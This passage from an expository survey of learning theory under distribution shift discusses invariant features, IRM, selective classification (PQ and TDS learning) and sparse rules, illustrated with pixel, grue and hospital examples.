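Under mild conditions, for any two distributions of numerical inputs, some transformation turns one into the other, so in principle the approach covers every covariate shift. But if the collection contains too many transformations, there may be no hypothesis that does well on all of them. Montasser and colleagues therefore also analyse a learner that looks for low error on as many transformations as possible. With enough data, if some hypothesis in the class has an error of at most ε/3 on k transformations, the learner has an error of at most 3ε on at least k transformations.

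Counting transformations does not solve Goodman's riddle, however. Suppose the collection contains three: leave the photograph alone, recolour the pixel, or recolour the pixel and also exchange cat for dog while keeping the old label. The rule x is perfect on the first two and x XOR y on the first and last, so the learner has no reason to prefer either. It has to know from elsewhere which transformations really preserve the label. (The one experiment in the paper, on the parity of strings of bits, doesn't test a change of distribution, because it permutes the positions of uniformly random bits, which leaves their distribution as it was.)

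### Features that stay the same across domains

When nobody can list the transformations, the learner can look for features that behave alike in all the training domains and hope that they also do so in new ones. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021) measure how far this hope is justified in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. A feature's *variation* is the largest distance between its distributions in any two domains, given the same label. When there are two labels, its *informativeness* is the distance between its distributions for the two labels, in the domain where they are closest.

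Suppose that 90 per cent of dogs and 10 per cent of cats stand on grass in one training domain, and 80 per cent of dogs and 20 per cent of cats do in another. Across these two domains, the feature "grass" has a variation of 0.1 and an informativeness of 0.6. If 10 per cent of dogs and 90 per cent of cats stand on grass in a new domain, the variation across all three domains is 0.8, eight times as large.

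An *expansion function* s limits this growth. If an informative feature has variation v across the training domains, its variation across all domains must be at most s(v). The function must increase with v, never be smaller than v, and approach 0 as v does. In this example, s(0.1) must be at least 0.8. Let V be the largest variation of any suitably scaled combination of a network's features. For a network whose last layer is linear, Ye and colleagues prove that the worst loss on any domain exceeds the worst loss on a training domain by at most a constant multiple of s(V). They also construct problems in which the best classifier on the training domains can do no better than this bound, up to a constant factor.

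No expansion function exists if an informative feature has no variation in training but some variation later. Ye and colleagues give the example of coloured digits, where every 0 is red and every 1 is blue in training, and the colours are swapped elsewhere. In the pixel example, the pixel's colour is harmless on its own because it carries no information about the animal in training. But the feature x XOR y is perfectly informative and stable in training, and reverses when the pixel turns yellow. An expansion function therefore exists only if the set of possible features excludes x XOR y.

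To see whether expansion functions exist in practice, Ye and colleagues trained thousands of networks on Office-Home, a set of object pictures in four styles, and measured about two million features. They found an expansion function only when they excluded features with an informativeness below 0.15. This is limited evidence, because the definition concerns what happens as the variation approaches zero, which they could not determine from a finite set of features. The measurement also uses the test domains, so a learner could not make it in advance. Variation across the training domains can still help in choosing between trained networks. When Ye and colleagues chose by accuracy minus a multiple of this variation, instead of by accuracy alone, average accuracy on unseen domains rose by 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points on three benchmarks.

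*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced IRM, a training method that searches for stable features. The network computes features, and a linear classifier turns them into a prediction. IRM looks for features that make the same classifier optimal in every training domain. Grass does not meet this condition if cats and dogs are equally common, because an animal on grass is then a dog with probability 90 per cent in one domain and 80 per cent in the other, so the best prediction differs. Ear shape may meet it. In practice, training minimises the average loss plus a penalty that grows as the shared classifier departs from the best one for each domain.

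How many domains this takes depends on the number of *shortcut features*, whose link to the label may change from domain to domain. *Core features* have the same link to the label in every domain. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a model with both kinds of feature and unlimited data from each domain. If the input is a linear function of the features, IRM finds the best rule based on core features alone when there are more training domains than shortcut features. With 1,000 shortcut features, it would need at least 1,001 domains. When there are too few domains, its solution relies on shortcuts, and some rule that uses only shortcuts even has a lower training loss than the best rule based on core features.

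In the non-linear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a network can satisfy IRM's penalty almost perfectly and match the best rule based on core features on the training domains, yet behave like an ordinarily trained network on nearly all inputs from a sufficiently different domain. If the shortcuts reverse there, its accuracy is close to zero. They extend these results to several proposed repairs of IRM, including one that penalises differences in loss between domains. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found that the practical version of IRM can miss natural invariances in very simple problems, and can do worse on new domains than ordinary training. Arjovsky and colleagues left the non-linear case unproved, but reported that two domains were often enough in their experiments. This is compatible with the later theorems,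 which show that IRM can fail but don't establish how often it does.

### Inputs in an arbitrary order

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, drop the assumption that the training domains are linked to later ones. They consider an infinite list of possible inputs and a *hierarchy*, a sequence of growing finite regions that eventually covers all of them. At level n, the learner sees the correct label of every input in the nth region. It succeeds if, from some level on, it always returns the ground truth f exactly, including on inputs it hasn't seen. The hierarchy can be arbitrary, or it can follow a natural order, such as presenting short strings before long ones or one hospital before another.

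They distinguish four goals, according to whether the level at which the learner succeeds may depend on the ground truth and on the hierarchy.

| Goal | May depend on the ground truth | May depend on the hierarchy | Achievable exactly when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | yes | yes | the class is countable |
| A2 | no | yes | the class is finite |
| A3 | yes | no | there are finitely many inputs |
| A4 | no | no | there are finitely many inputs |

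The last two rows hold for every class with more than two hypotheses.

A class is countable if its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all computer programs can. To achieve A1, the learner goes through the numbered list and returns the first hypothesis that fits the labels so far. If the ground truth is number 50, each of the 49 hypotheses before it is wrong on some input. The hierarchy eventually reveals all of those inputs, and from then on the learner returns number 50. Conversely, a learner that achieves A1 must return each hypothesis in response to some finite set of labelled inputs. There are only countably many such sets, so the class must be countable. Even some very simple classes are uncountable, such as the rules that divide the fractions between 0 and 1 at any real cut-off, which have VC-dimension 1.

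For A2, a region of 20 inputs can be labelled in at most 2^20 ways. The learner returns one hypothesis for each labelling, so it can identify at most about a million hypotheses by that level. Every level has a finite limit like this, so no single level works for all members of an infinite class.

One class contains, for each input, the rule that labels that input 1 and all others 0. After a thousand labels of 0, the ground truth could still be any rule whose 1 comes later. No common level exists, even though the VC-dimension is 1 and a learner that always predicts 0 only ever makes one mistake. Yang and colleagues then add the rule that labels everything 0. A learner that tries this rule first identifies it immediately when it is true, but no finite amount of data rules out the alternatives. Its success depends on which hypothesis it tries first, as with green and grue.

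The proof for A3 and A4 needs only three hypotheses. As there are only two labels, at least two of the three hypotheses agree on any input. With infinitely many inputs, some pair agrees on infinitely many of them. A hierarchy can start with any finite number of these inputs, and the learner then can't tell which of the pair is true. The only exceptions are trivial, such as a class of two hypotheses that agree on just 100 inputs, where any 101 inputs are enough to tell them apart.

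A version of the result also holds when the learner needs only an approximate answer and trains on random samples. If the test distribution gives every input a positive probability and the class has at least three hypotheses, then by Theorem 18 there is a training distribution with infinitely many possible inputs, and an ε above zero, for which every learner fails at every sample size, meaning that for some ground truth in the class, its test error exceeds ε with probability at least one half. The proof, which resembles those of the 2010 impossibility theorems, uses a training distribution that covers only inputs on which two of the hypotheses agree. The earlier theorems relied on specially built examples, whereas this one applies to any class of three or more hypotheses. Yang and colleagues show that if the training distribution instead gives every input a positive probability and the class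 is finite, some sample size is enough for every ground truth.

Useful bounds do exist for a fixed hierarchy. Yang and colleagues cite one for finite automata, simple machines that read a string symbol by symbol and have a fixed number of internal states. If the ground truth is an automaton with at most q states, its answers on all strings up to length 2q − 2 determine it, so strings of up to 18 symbols are enough for ten states. Theorems about how transformers handle inputs longer than those they trained on are of the same kind. But ordering the same strings differently can make the required level grow faster with q than any function chosen in advance. Yang and colleagues conclude that a guarantee always depends on both the hypothesis class and the particular way inputs are divided into seen and unseen.

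### Why the two answers are compatible

The positive and negative theorems differ in how the unseen domains are chosen. Suppose that each domain contains only red-pixel or only yellow-pixel photographs, and that 5 per cent of domains are yellow. A random sample of 100 domains misses the yellow ones with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent, and a single yellow domain exposes x XOR y. If only one domain in a thousand is yellow, the sample will probably miss them all. But a learner that fails only on yellow domains still succeeds on 99.9 per cent of domains, which satisfies Dwork and colleagues' criterion. In Yang and colleagues' setting, an adversary can withhold every yellow photograph indefinitely, and the learner must classify them all correctly.

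Each positive result assumes some link between the training distributions and the new ones: random sampling, a known list of transformations, or a limit on how much a feature's variation can grow. The negative theorems show that some such link is necessary, but not which one is right for a given application. Random sampling is a strong assumption. Dwork and colleagues were motivated by the problem of applying medical research from a few well-funded institutions to remote communities that have no access to them. Those institutions are hardly a random sample of the places that treat patients, so the theorem doesn't directly cover this problem.

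## Can a learner tell which unfamiliar inputs it should not judge?

The guarantees so far are for learners that must label every input. A learner that may decline to answer needs no link between the inputs in D and D′, as long as the ground truth f stays the same and belongs to the hypothesis class. Such learners, known as *selective classifiers*, go back to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition, but theorists mostly studied them with D′ equal to D. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first guarantees for an arbitrary D′. One of its examples is a system trained on lung scans from before 2019, which may therefore miss the signs of COVID-19.

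### Rejecting single inputs

Their model is called *PQ learning*, after their names for the two distributions. The learner receives m labelled examples from D and m unlabelled inputs from D′. It returns a hypothesis h and a set of inputs on which to use it, and rejects all others. Two rates must both be small:

- the error on D′, which is the fraction of test inputs that the learner accepts and mislabels
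- the rejection rate on D, which is the fraction of inputs from the training distribution that it rejects.

A learner can easily avoid errors on D′ alone by rejecting everything, or avoid rejections on D alone by rejecting nothing. Rejections are counted on D because D′ may consist entirely of inputs that nobody could label from the training data, and no learner could then guarantee both few errors and few rejections on D′. The rejection rate on D′ is at most the rate on D plus the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any event. If the distributions are the same, the learner therefore rejects almost nothing.

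Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

1. Train h on the labelled examples.
2. Search the class for a rule c that agrees with h on all the training examples and disagrees with it on as many of the accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a fraction ε of the test sample, reject every input on which c and h differ, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop.

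The learner can do this search by ordinary training. It builds an artificial data set with m + 1 copies of each training input, labelled as h labels it, and one copy of each accepted test input, given the opposite of h's label. The rule with the fewest errors on this data set is the required c. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test sample, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

Suppose that a mango is good if its softness lies in a certain interval. The shopper has tasted good mangoes with softness from 0.4 to 0.6, and bad ones from 0.15 to 0.2 and from 0.8 to 0.9. Half of the winter mangoes have softness below 0.15, 30 per cent are between 0.2 and 0.4, and 20 per cent are between 0.4 and 0.6. If h is "good from 0.4 to 0.6", the rule "good from just above 0.2 to 0.6" also fits everything she has tasted, and Rejectron rejects the 30 per cent on which the two differ. It then stops,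 because all the intervals that fit agree on the rest. It labels the mangoes below 0.15 bad, although she has never tasted any that hard. Rejectron rejects an input because rules that fit the training data disagree on it, so it can fail to reject an unfamiliar input on which they agree.

The error bound has a short proof. The ground truth f is in the class and fits the training data, so it is always one of the candidates for c. When Rejectron stops, no candidate disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the test sample, so h mislabels at most that fraction of it. This holds for any test inputs, even ones chosen by an adversary who knows h. Rejectron also never rejects a training example, because c agrees with h on all of them. By the classical argument, a rejection rule of limited complexity that accepts the whole training sample will probably accept most other inputs from D.

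For a class of VC-dimension d, the theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rejection rate on D is at most ε* and the error on D′ at most 2ε*, where

ε* = √(8d · ln(2m)/m) + 8 · ln(16/δ)/m.

For intervals, which have VC-dimension 2, the theorem allows up to 13 per cent rejections and 26 per cent errors when δ = 0.01 and there are 10,000 examples of each kind. With a million of each, these limits fall to 1.5 and 3.1 per cent. Halving the error takes about four times as much data, compared with about twice as much when D′ equals D. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can avoid this greater need for data.

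The guarantee also weakens quickly when no rule in the class is perfect. If the best rule errs on 2 per cent of each distribution, no learner can guarantee error and rejection rates both below 5 per cent.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version, which trains a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs and rejects inputs that clearly belong to the test set. The training data were 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. Half of one test set was near-copies of a few letters that the letter classifier had misread. SelectiveNet, a network that decides what to reject without seeing the test inputs, failed on these copies, while the simplified method kept both errors and rejections low. In another test set, half of the letters were capitals. SelectiveNet's error rate there was only 0.8 per cent, but it rejected 46 per cent of the test set and 21 per cent of ordinary lower-case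 letters. The simplified method also made few errors, and most of the letters it rejected were capitals.

Rejections can themselves be harmful. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a learner may mostly reject inputs from groups that are rare in the training data, and that designers may rely on abstention instead of collecting more representative data. They advise against PQ learning in such cases.

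### The cost in computation

The search for c is harder than ordinary learning because usually no rule fits the artificial data set perfectly. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) showed that a weaker tool, a *reliable* learner, is enough. Such a learner almost never makes one kind of error, such as false positives, but may make the other. The paper's algorithm separates the inputs that h labels 0 from those it labels 1. In each part, it looks for rules that pick out many test inputs but hardly any training inputs, and rejects any input those rules pick out.

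They also proved the converse, that any PQ learner yields a reliable learner. This makes efficient PQ learning unlikely even for conjunctions, which are rules such as "fever and cough and no rash", because it would imply an efficient way to PAC-learn DNF formulas, which join conjunctions with "or". Finding such a method is a long-standing open problem.

The problem is easier when D has a known and convenient form. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gave the first efficient PQ learners for linear rules with Gaussian (bell-shaped) training inputs, and for decision trees with uniformly random bits. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extended this to DNF formulas. For formulas of size s on n uniformly random bits, its method takes time n^O(log² s), where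 earlier ones took about n^√s. The method looks for a polynomial in the features whose average, over the inputs with a given predicted label, is much larger in testing than in training. It rejects the inputs on which the polynomial is largest, then repeats.

### Refusing a whole test set

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) proposed a coarser alternative, TDS learning, in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*. The learner again receives labelled examples from D and unlabelled inputs from D′, but it either refuses the entire test set or accepts it and returns a hypothesis for all of it. It must satisfy two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ. *Soundness* means that if the learner accepts, its hypothesis errs on at most a fraction ε of D′. *Completeness* means that the learner accepts if D′ equals D, which prevents it from satisfying the definition by refusing everything.

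One way to test D′ is to compare *moments*, which are averages of products of features, such as the average softness or the average of softness times colour. Suppose one polynomial is never above the ground truth f, another is never below it, and the average squared gap between them is small on D. This average depends only on moments, so if the moments of D and D′ match up to a high enough degree, it is also small on D′. A polynomial that fits the training data well will then do well on D′ too.

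Klivans and colleagues have a more direct test for linear rules whose boundary passes through the origin. Suppose there are two features and the training data fix the boundary's direction to within one degree either way. The label is then uncertain only in two opposite wedges of two degrees each, which contain about 1.1 per cent of Gaussian inputs. If 2 per cent of the test inputs lie in the wedges, the hypothesis misclassifies at most 2 per cent of all test inputs, and the learner can accept. The learner refuses if 30 per cent lie there. The test does not depend on distance from the origin, so the learner can accept inputs far beyond any in the training data.

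If the boundary may lie anywhere, it can be so far from the centre that nearly all training examples have the same label, and the learner cannot locate it. In that case, Klivans and colleagues use moments to check that few test inputs lie beyond the boundary. The table gives their running times for n features.

| Class of rules | Training inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, boundary through the origin | log-concave (includes Gaussian) | polynomial in n/ε |
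| Linear, boundary anywhere | Gaussian | n^O(log(1/ε)) |
| Decision trees of size s | uniformly random bits | n^O(log(s/ε)) |
| Monotone (changing a 0 to a 1 never turns a "yes" into a "no") | uniformly random bits | at least 2^Ω(n) |
| Convex regions | Gaussian | at least 2^Ω(n) |

The last two rows are lower bounds for any TDS learner, whereas ordinary PAC learning of the same classes takes about 2^√n steps. For 100 features, ignoring constants, PAC learning takes about a thousand steps and TDS learning takes at least about 10^30.

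Completeness guarantees acceptance only when the distribution has not changed. Goel and colleagues point out that the moment test may therefore reject a test set because of a shift far too small to affect the error noticeably. Their *tolerant* learners must also accept if D and D′ differ by at most a constant multiple of ε. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient TDS algorithms for neural networks. For networks with one hidden layer and smooth (sigmoid) units, the algorithm runs in polynomial time if the training inputs are bounded and satisfy a further regularity condition.

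A PQ learner was already known to serve as a TDS learner. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove the converse for learners that work with any D. When a TDS learner refuses, it has detected a difference between m test inputs and m training inputs. Replacing the training inputs with test inputs one at a time must change its decision at some point, which gives a weak test for single inputs. The paper's algorithm combines many such tests to divide the inputs into three kinds of region: those that the TDS learner accepts, those that contain almost only test inputs, which the algorithm rejects, and those that contain almost no test inputs, where errors hardly matter. The difficulty of PQ learning therefore carries over to TDS learning without assumptions about D, even for linear rules with a margin between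 the two classes. The paper also shows that linear rules can be learned efficiently if, before seeing the test set, the learner may ask for the labels of inputs it chooses.

*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) improves the guarantee when no rule in the class is perfect. If the best rule errs on 5 per cent of the data and nothing changes between training and testing, the earlier definition allows an error of 15 per cent. The new definition requires that, for every rule g in the class, the learned rule h disagrees with g on test inputs at most as often as g errs in training, plus ε. This reduces the allowed error to about 10 per cent. An algorithm that meets this requirement can also be converted efficiently into an ordinary learner with about 5 per cent error.

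### Yellow photographs

Suppose that, in the pixel example, the class contains both the correct rule, x, and x XOR y, and that Rejectron starts with h = x. The candidate x XOR y agrees with h on all the red-pixel training photographs and disagrees with it on all the yellow-pixel test photographs, so Rejectron rejects all the test photographs in the first round. Its error on D′ and its rejection rate on D are both zero, so it meets the definition of PQ learning even though it labels none of the test photographs.

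Other PQ learners can hardly do better, because their data fit both possible rules, x and x XOR y. If a learner accepts a fraction a of the photographs, its errors under the two rules add up to a, so one of them is at least a/2. To guarantee an error of at most 1 per cent, it must reject at least 98 per cent of the photographs.

A TDS learner must refuse the test set for the same reason. It would have to refuse even if only half of the photographs were yellow, since its error could then be 25 per cent or more. A PQ learner could still label the red half. Stavropoulos's condition also leads to refusal. Both rules have no training error, so h would have to agree with both on nearly all the test photographs, which it cannot do because they give opposite labels to every yellow one.

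The efficient algorithms for Gaussian or uniform training inputs avoid this problem only because their assumptions exclude it. If the training inputs were uniformly random bits, half the training photographs would have a yellow pixel, and these would expose x XOR y.

A person would classify the yellow photographs without hesitation. Abstaining protects the learner in case the true rule is x XOR y, but it doesn't explain why a person or a practical network is right to ignore that possibility. It also protects the learner only on inputs that are common enough in the test sample. If yellow photographs make up 1 per cent of the sample and ε is 2 per cent, Rejectron may accept and mislabel all of them.

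The learner needs a smaller class of rules to label the yellow photographs. Suppose the class no longer contains x XOR y but still contains one rule that answers "cat" whenever the pixel is yellow and another that answers "dog" whenever it is yellow. The first disagrees with x on the yellow dogs and the second on the yellow cats, so Rejectron still rejects everything, in two rounds instead of one. If the class contains only x and its opposite, Rejectron accepts all the photographs and labels them correctly. Limiting the class to rules that use a single feature would remove all three wrong rules that fit the training data, because each uses the pixel as well as the animal. Aaronson and colleagues propose this kind of restriction.

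## Why would a rule that uses few features carry over to new data?

If the learner is limited to rules that use few features, the training distribution D and the test distribution D′ need to have less in common. In the pixel example, if neither the learner's rule nor the correct one uses the corner pixel, its colour doesn't affect how often the two rules disagree, so it can change freely between training and testing. Aaronson and colleagues formalise this in a theorem that resembles the classical one, except that D′ may differ from D in any way on the features that neither rule uses.

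### The cost of searching for the right features

Suppose each input has n features, such as the answers to n yes-or-no questions on a hospital admission form. A hypothesis h is *k-sparse* if it depends on at most k of them. Aaronson and colleagues build the class of k-sparse hypotheses by taking a base class of rules on k features and applying each rule to every choice of k features from the n. *Feat(h)* is the set of features h depends on, meaning those whose values can affect its output. If a rule diagnoses an infection from "fever, and either a cough or a rash", Feat(h) contains those three symptoms, so the rule is 3-sparse even if the form has 1,000 questions.

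The learner doesn't know in advance which features matter, so its class must include rules for every choice of k features. A larger class usually needs more data, but here the increase is modest. If M classes each have a VC-dimension of at most d, all of them together have a VC-dimension of at most

4d + 10 ln M.

To see why, suppose the combined class shatters s inputs, meaning it labels them in all 2^s ways. At least one of the M classes must then produce at least 1/M of these labellings. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC-dimension d can label s inputs in at most as many ways as there are to choose d or fewer of them. Dividing this number by 2^s gives the probability of getting at most d heads in s tosses of a fair coin, so that probability must be at least 1/M. But getting so few heads is very unlikely when s is well above 2d. By the Chernoff bound, the probability is at most exp(−(s/2 −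 d)²/(2s)). Combining the two bounds gives s/2 − d ≤ √(2s ln M), and solving for s gives the result. Because M appears only inside a logarithm, combining even a very large number of classes adds little to the VC-dimension.

There are at most n^k ways to choose k features from n, so the class of k-sparse rules has a VC-dimension of at most 4d + 10k ln n, where d is now the VC-dimension of the base class. Take n = 1,000 yes-or-no features and k = 3, and let the base class contain all 256 rules on three such features. These rules can label the eight possible combinations of answers in every way, so d is 8 and the bound is 32 + 207, or about 239. By comparison, the class of all rules on 1,000 features has a VC-dimension of 2^1000, a number with 302 digits. Increasing n to a million raises the bound for 3-sparse rules only to about 446.

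The true VC-dimension is even lower, at most 35. There are about 166 million ways to choose three features from 1,000, and 256 rules for each choice, so the class has at most 43 billion rules. Shattering s inputs takes 2^s different rules, so shattering 36 inputs would take about 69 billion.

However, sparsity does not always reduce the amount of training data needed. For linear rules that use 20 of the 1,000 features, the formula gives 1,466, which is higher than the VC-dimension of the class of all linear rules on 1,000 features (1,001). The more important benefit of sparsity is that the guarantee covers many more test distributions.

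### The theorem and its proof

Let A be the set of features that the learner's rule h or the ground truth f uses, or Feat(h) ∪ Feat(f). D and D′ agree on A if every event that concerns only these features has the same probability under both. Theorem 3 of Aaronson and colleagues assumes that f is k-sparse. It states that, for some constant C,

m ≥ C · ((d + k log n)/ε) · log(1/(δε))

training examples are enough to guarantee the following with probability at least 1 − δ. Every k-sparse h that fits all the examples errs on at most a fraction ε of D′, for every D′ that agrees with D on A.

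Suppose patients have the infection exactly when they have a fever and either a cough or a rash. The learner's rule h is "fever, and either a cough or recent travel". The set A then contains four features: fever, cough, rash and recent travel. The proof has four steps.

1. The class of 3-sparse rules contains f and has a finite VC-dimension. By the classical theorem, a large enough sample makes it probable that every 3-sparse rule that fits it has a small error on D. Say that h errs on 3 per cent of D.
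2. The rules f and h disagree about a patient only if the patient has a fever, no cough, and exactly one of rash and recent travel. Whether h is wrong therefore depends only on the four answers in A, and the other 996 make no difference.
3. The error of h on any distribution is therefore the probability of these particular combinations of the four answers.
4. D and D′ give these combinations the same probability, so h also errs on exactly 3 per cent of D′.

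The rule loses no accuracy between D and D′, even if every patient in D′ gives answers to the other 996 questions that nobody gave in D. With a VC-dimension of 239, ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and a constant of 1, the classical formula gives a sample size of about 36,000 patients. In this small case, counting the rules directly shows that 567 patients are enough. A rule that is wrong on more than 5 per cent of patients is right on all 567 with probability below 0.95^567. There are 43 billion rules, so the probability that any such rule is right on all 567 is below 43 billion times that figure, which is less than 1 per cent.

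Only the first step uses the limit on the number of features. The other three steps hold for any two rules. But if h uses all 1,000 features, A contains all of them, and the theorem applies only when D′ equals D. When both rules are k-sparse, A has at most 2k features, so with k = 3, at least 994 of the 1,000 features can change in any way.

The learner can choose h without knowing D′ or Feat(f), because the theorem covers every k-sparse rule that fits the sample and every suitable test distribution at once. But A depends on h, so two rules that fit the same sample may carry over to different test distributions. For example, the rule that uses travel is safe at a second hospital only if travel has the same relation to the three symptoms there, a condition that a rule using only the symptoms would not need.

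In the pixel example, let the two features be the animal x and the pixel's colour y, with k = 1. The only 1-sparse rule that fits a sample with both cats and dogs is x, so A contains only the animal. If cats and dogs are equally common in both sets of photographs, the theorem guarantees success on the photographs with a yellow pixel. The divergence and the weight ratio gave no guarantee here because they also depended on the pixel's colour.

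### Partial overlap and noisy labels

Two real hospitals will rarely agree exactly on the relevant features. Theorem 4 needs only partial agreement, measured by the weight ratio ρ(ε), now calculated for the features in A alone. If this ratio is at least r, the sample size is the one in Theorem 3 with rε in place of ε.

With r = 0.1, for example, and everything else as before, the learner needs about 474,000 patients instead of 36,000.

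In the pixel example, if 90 per cent of the test photographs show dogs but only half the training photographs do, r is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The learner then needs roughly twice as many photographs, whatever the colour of the pixel. If the training photographs contained no dogs, r would be zero and the theorem would give no guarantee. Sparsity helps when irrelevant features take new values, but combinations of relevant features that are common in the test data must still appear in the training data.

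Both theorems assume that some k-sparse rule is always right. Theorem 9 drops this assumption and allows labels to be noisy, or even to follow different rules in D and D′. It applies the earlier bound for classes without a perfect rule to k-sparse rules. A is now Feat(h) ∪ Feat(f*), where f* is the k-sparse rule that achieves λ. If the weight ratio on A is at least r, then with enough data the k-sparse rule h with the fewest training errors satisfies

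err_D′(h) ≤ (opt + λ)/r + ε.

Suppose that opt, the lowest error of any k-sparse rule on D, is 4 per cent, f* errs on 5 per cent of D and 6 per cent of D′, r is one half, and ε is 1 per cent. Given enough data, the theorem guarantees that h errs on at most opt + rε = 4.5 per cent of D. By the triangle inequality, h and f* disagree on at most 4.5 + 5 = 9.5 per cent of D. Whether they disagree depends only on features in A, so disagreements can be at most twice as common on D′, or 19 per cent. Since f* errs on 6 per cent of D′, h errs on at most 19 + 6 = 25 per cent of D′. The formula gives 31 per cent because, for simplicity, it also divides the error of f* on D′ by r.

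The required sample size is on the order of (d + k log n + log(1/δ))/(rε)². Unlike in Theorems 3 and 4, more data cannot bring the bound to zero, because the terms opt and λ remain. Even with perfect agreement on A, the bound is above opt + λ, and λ already includes the errors of f* on both distributions.

### Green, grue and the number of features

Aaronson and colleagues apply the theorem to Goodman's riddle with two features, the date t and a feature e that is 1 for emeralds and 0 for sapphires. The label is 1 for green and 0 for blue. The correct rule is e, since emeralds are green and sapphires are blue at any date. The grue rule gives e before 2030 and 1 − e from then on. Both rules fit all the data seen before 2030.

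With k = 1, the learner must choose a rule that uses either the kind of stone or the date. This excludes the grue rule, which uses both. A rule that uses only the date would have to call every stone green in some periods and blue in others, so it fails on a sample that mixes emeralds and sapphires in no particular order. (This assumes that the base class contains only simple rules about dates, such as a single cut-off. If it contained every possible rule about dates, its VC-dimension would be infinite, and the learner could memorise each stone's colour by the time it saw the stone.) Only the correct rule remains, and the theorem still applies to it after 2030 as long as emeralds and sapphires stay about as common as before.

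With k = 2, the class contains the grue rule, which fits the data as well as the correct rule does. For this rule, A includes the date, and D and D′ have no dates in common, so neither Theorem 3 nor Theorem 4 applies to the grue rule's performance after 2030. Both still apply to the correct rule, because Feat(h) and Feat(f) contain only the kind of stone. The theorems therefore support a form of Occam's razor: among rules that fit the data, choose one that uses few features.

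This argument depends on the sapphires. If the learner had seen only emeralds, the rule "green before 2030, blue from then on" would fit all the evidence using only the date, so setting k = 1 would not exclude it. The learner would have to set k = 0 to prefer "everything is green", which uses no features.

Choosing a small k also assumes that the ground truth depends on few features. If emeralds turned blue in 2030, the ground truth would need two features, but the green rule would fit all the earlier data perfectly, so a learner with k = 1 would have no reason to try k = 2. The theorem would still be true, because it assumes that f is 1-sparse, but no evidence from before 2030 could show that this assumption was wrong.

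Goodman's point about the choice of language also applies to the choice of features. If the learner receives the grue rule's output as a feature in place of e, the grue rule is 1-sparse and the correct rule is not. The theorem still holds for this learner, but with k = 1 the learner would choose the grue rule and be wrong about every stone from 2030 on.

Aaronson and colleagues accept this dependence. They assume that experience always arrives through distinguished features, such as visual and auditory channels. This is plausible for people, since the eye responds to the light from a stone and not to the date. But sparsity then answers Goodman only for someone who already accepts a list of basic features. A suitable list is harder to find for photographs, whose raw features are pixels. No single pixel distinguishes cats from dogs, so the 1-sparse solution to the pixel example works only if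 the feature "cat or dog" has already been computed. *Subspace juntas*, which depend on a few directions in the space of inputs instead of a few listed features, remove part of the dependence on a list.

### What the learner can and cannot check

The learner's rule h can fail on new data even if D and D′ agree on the features of the correct rule f. In Aaronson and colleagues' counterexample, which has the same form as the pixel example, f is x₁, h is x₁ XOR x₂, and a change in x₂ alone makes h wrong on every test input. Agreement on the features of h is not enough either. If we swap the two rules, so that f is x₁ XOR x₂ and h is x₁, then h uses only the unchanged feature and is again always wrong.

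The training data and new data must also match in how often features occur together. Suppose half of the training patients have both a fever and a cough, the rest have neither, and the correct diagnosis depends only on fever. The rule "ill if coughing" fits the training data perfectly. At another hospital, half the patients have a fever and half have a cough, but the two symptoms are independent. Each symptom is as common as before, but the cough rule is now wrong half the time. The cough rule relies on a shortcut feature, but it uses only one feature, just like the correct rule, so even k = 1 does not exclude it.

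In practice, nobody knows Feat(f). After training, the learner can identify Feat(h) and use unlabelled inputs to compare D and D′ on those features. If h uses three yes-or-no features, this means comparing the frequencies of eight combinations. The learner cannot make the same comparison for features that f uses but h does not.

If f is k-sparse, a learner can partly get round this by listing every k-sparse rule that fits the sample. The list must include f, because f fits every training example. The learner can then check, for each rule on the list, that D and D′ agree on the features of h together with those of that rule. If they always do, the theorem's condition holds whichever rule is correct. For k = 3 and n = 1,000, a computer can search all 43 billion rules, but for k = 10 there are about 2.6 × 10^23 choices of features, before counting the rules for each. The check can also fail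 even though h would have done well, because the list may include rules that use irrelevant features that have changed. And the method assumes that f is k-sparse, which a learner cannot confirm from the training data.

Sparse rules, which depend on only a few unknown variables, are also known as *juntas*. Earlier work on juntas mainly looked for efficient ways to identify the variables, often assuming that inputs are uniformly distributed. Aaronson and colleagues instead use sparsity to state when a rule will carry over to new data, and their theorems apply to a k-sparse rule however the learner found it. But the theorems assume a class that contains only sparse rules, so they give no reason to expect that a learner with access to all the features, such as a neural network, will choose a sparse one.

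### From California to Texas

Aaronson and colleagues also tested whether sparser models do better after a real change of distribution, using a method that lets the experimenter vary the number of features. Their task was to predict whether a working adult earns more than $50,000 a year. It comes from *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a set of prediction tasks based on US census surveys, along with software called Folktables for downloading the data. Aaronson and colleagues trained models on 2024 data from California and tested them on data from Texas. They kept only people in the 30 occupations most common in California, which left 81,451 Californians and 58,797 Texans.

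They combined the features of all five Folktables tasks, except income itself, which gave 29 features. They gave each category of a feature such as occupation its own column, with 1 for people in that category and 0 for everyone else. This produced 711 columns, of which only 287 came from the ten features that Folktables recommends for predicting income.

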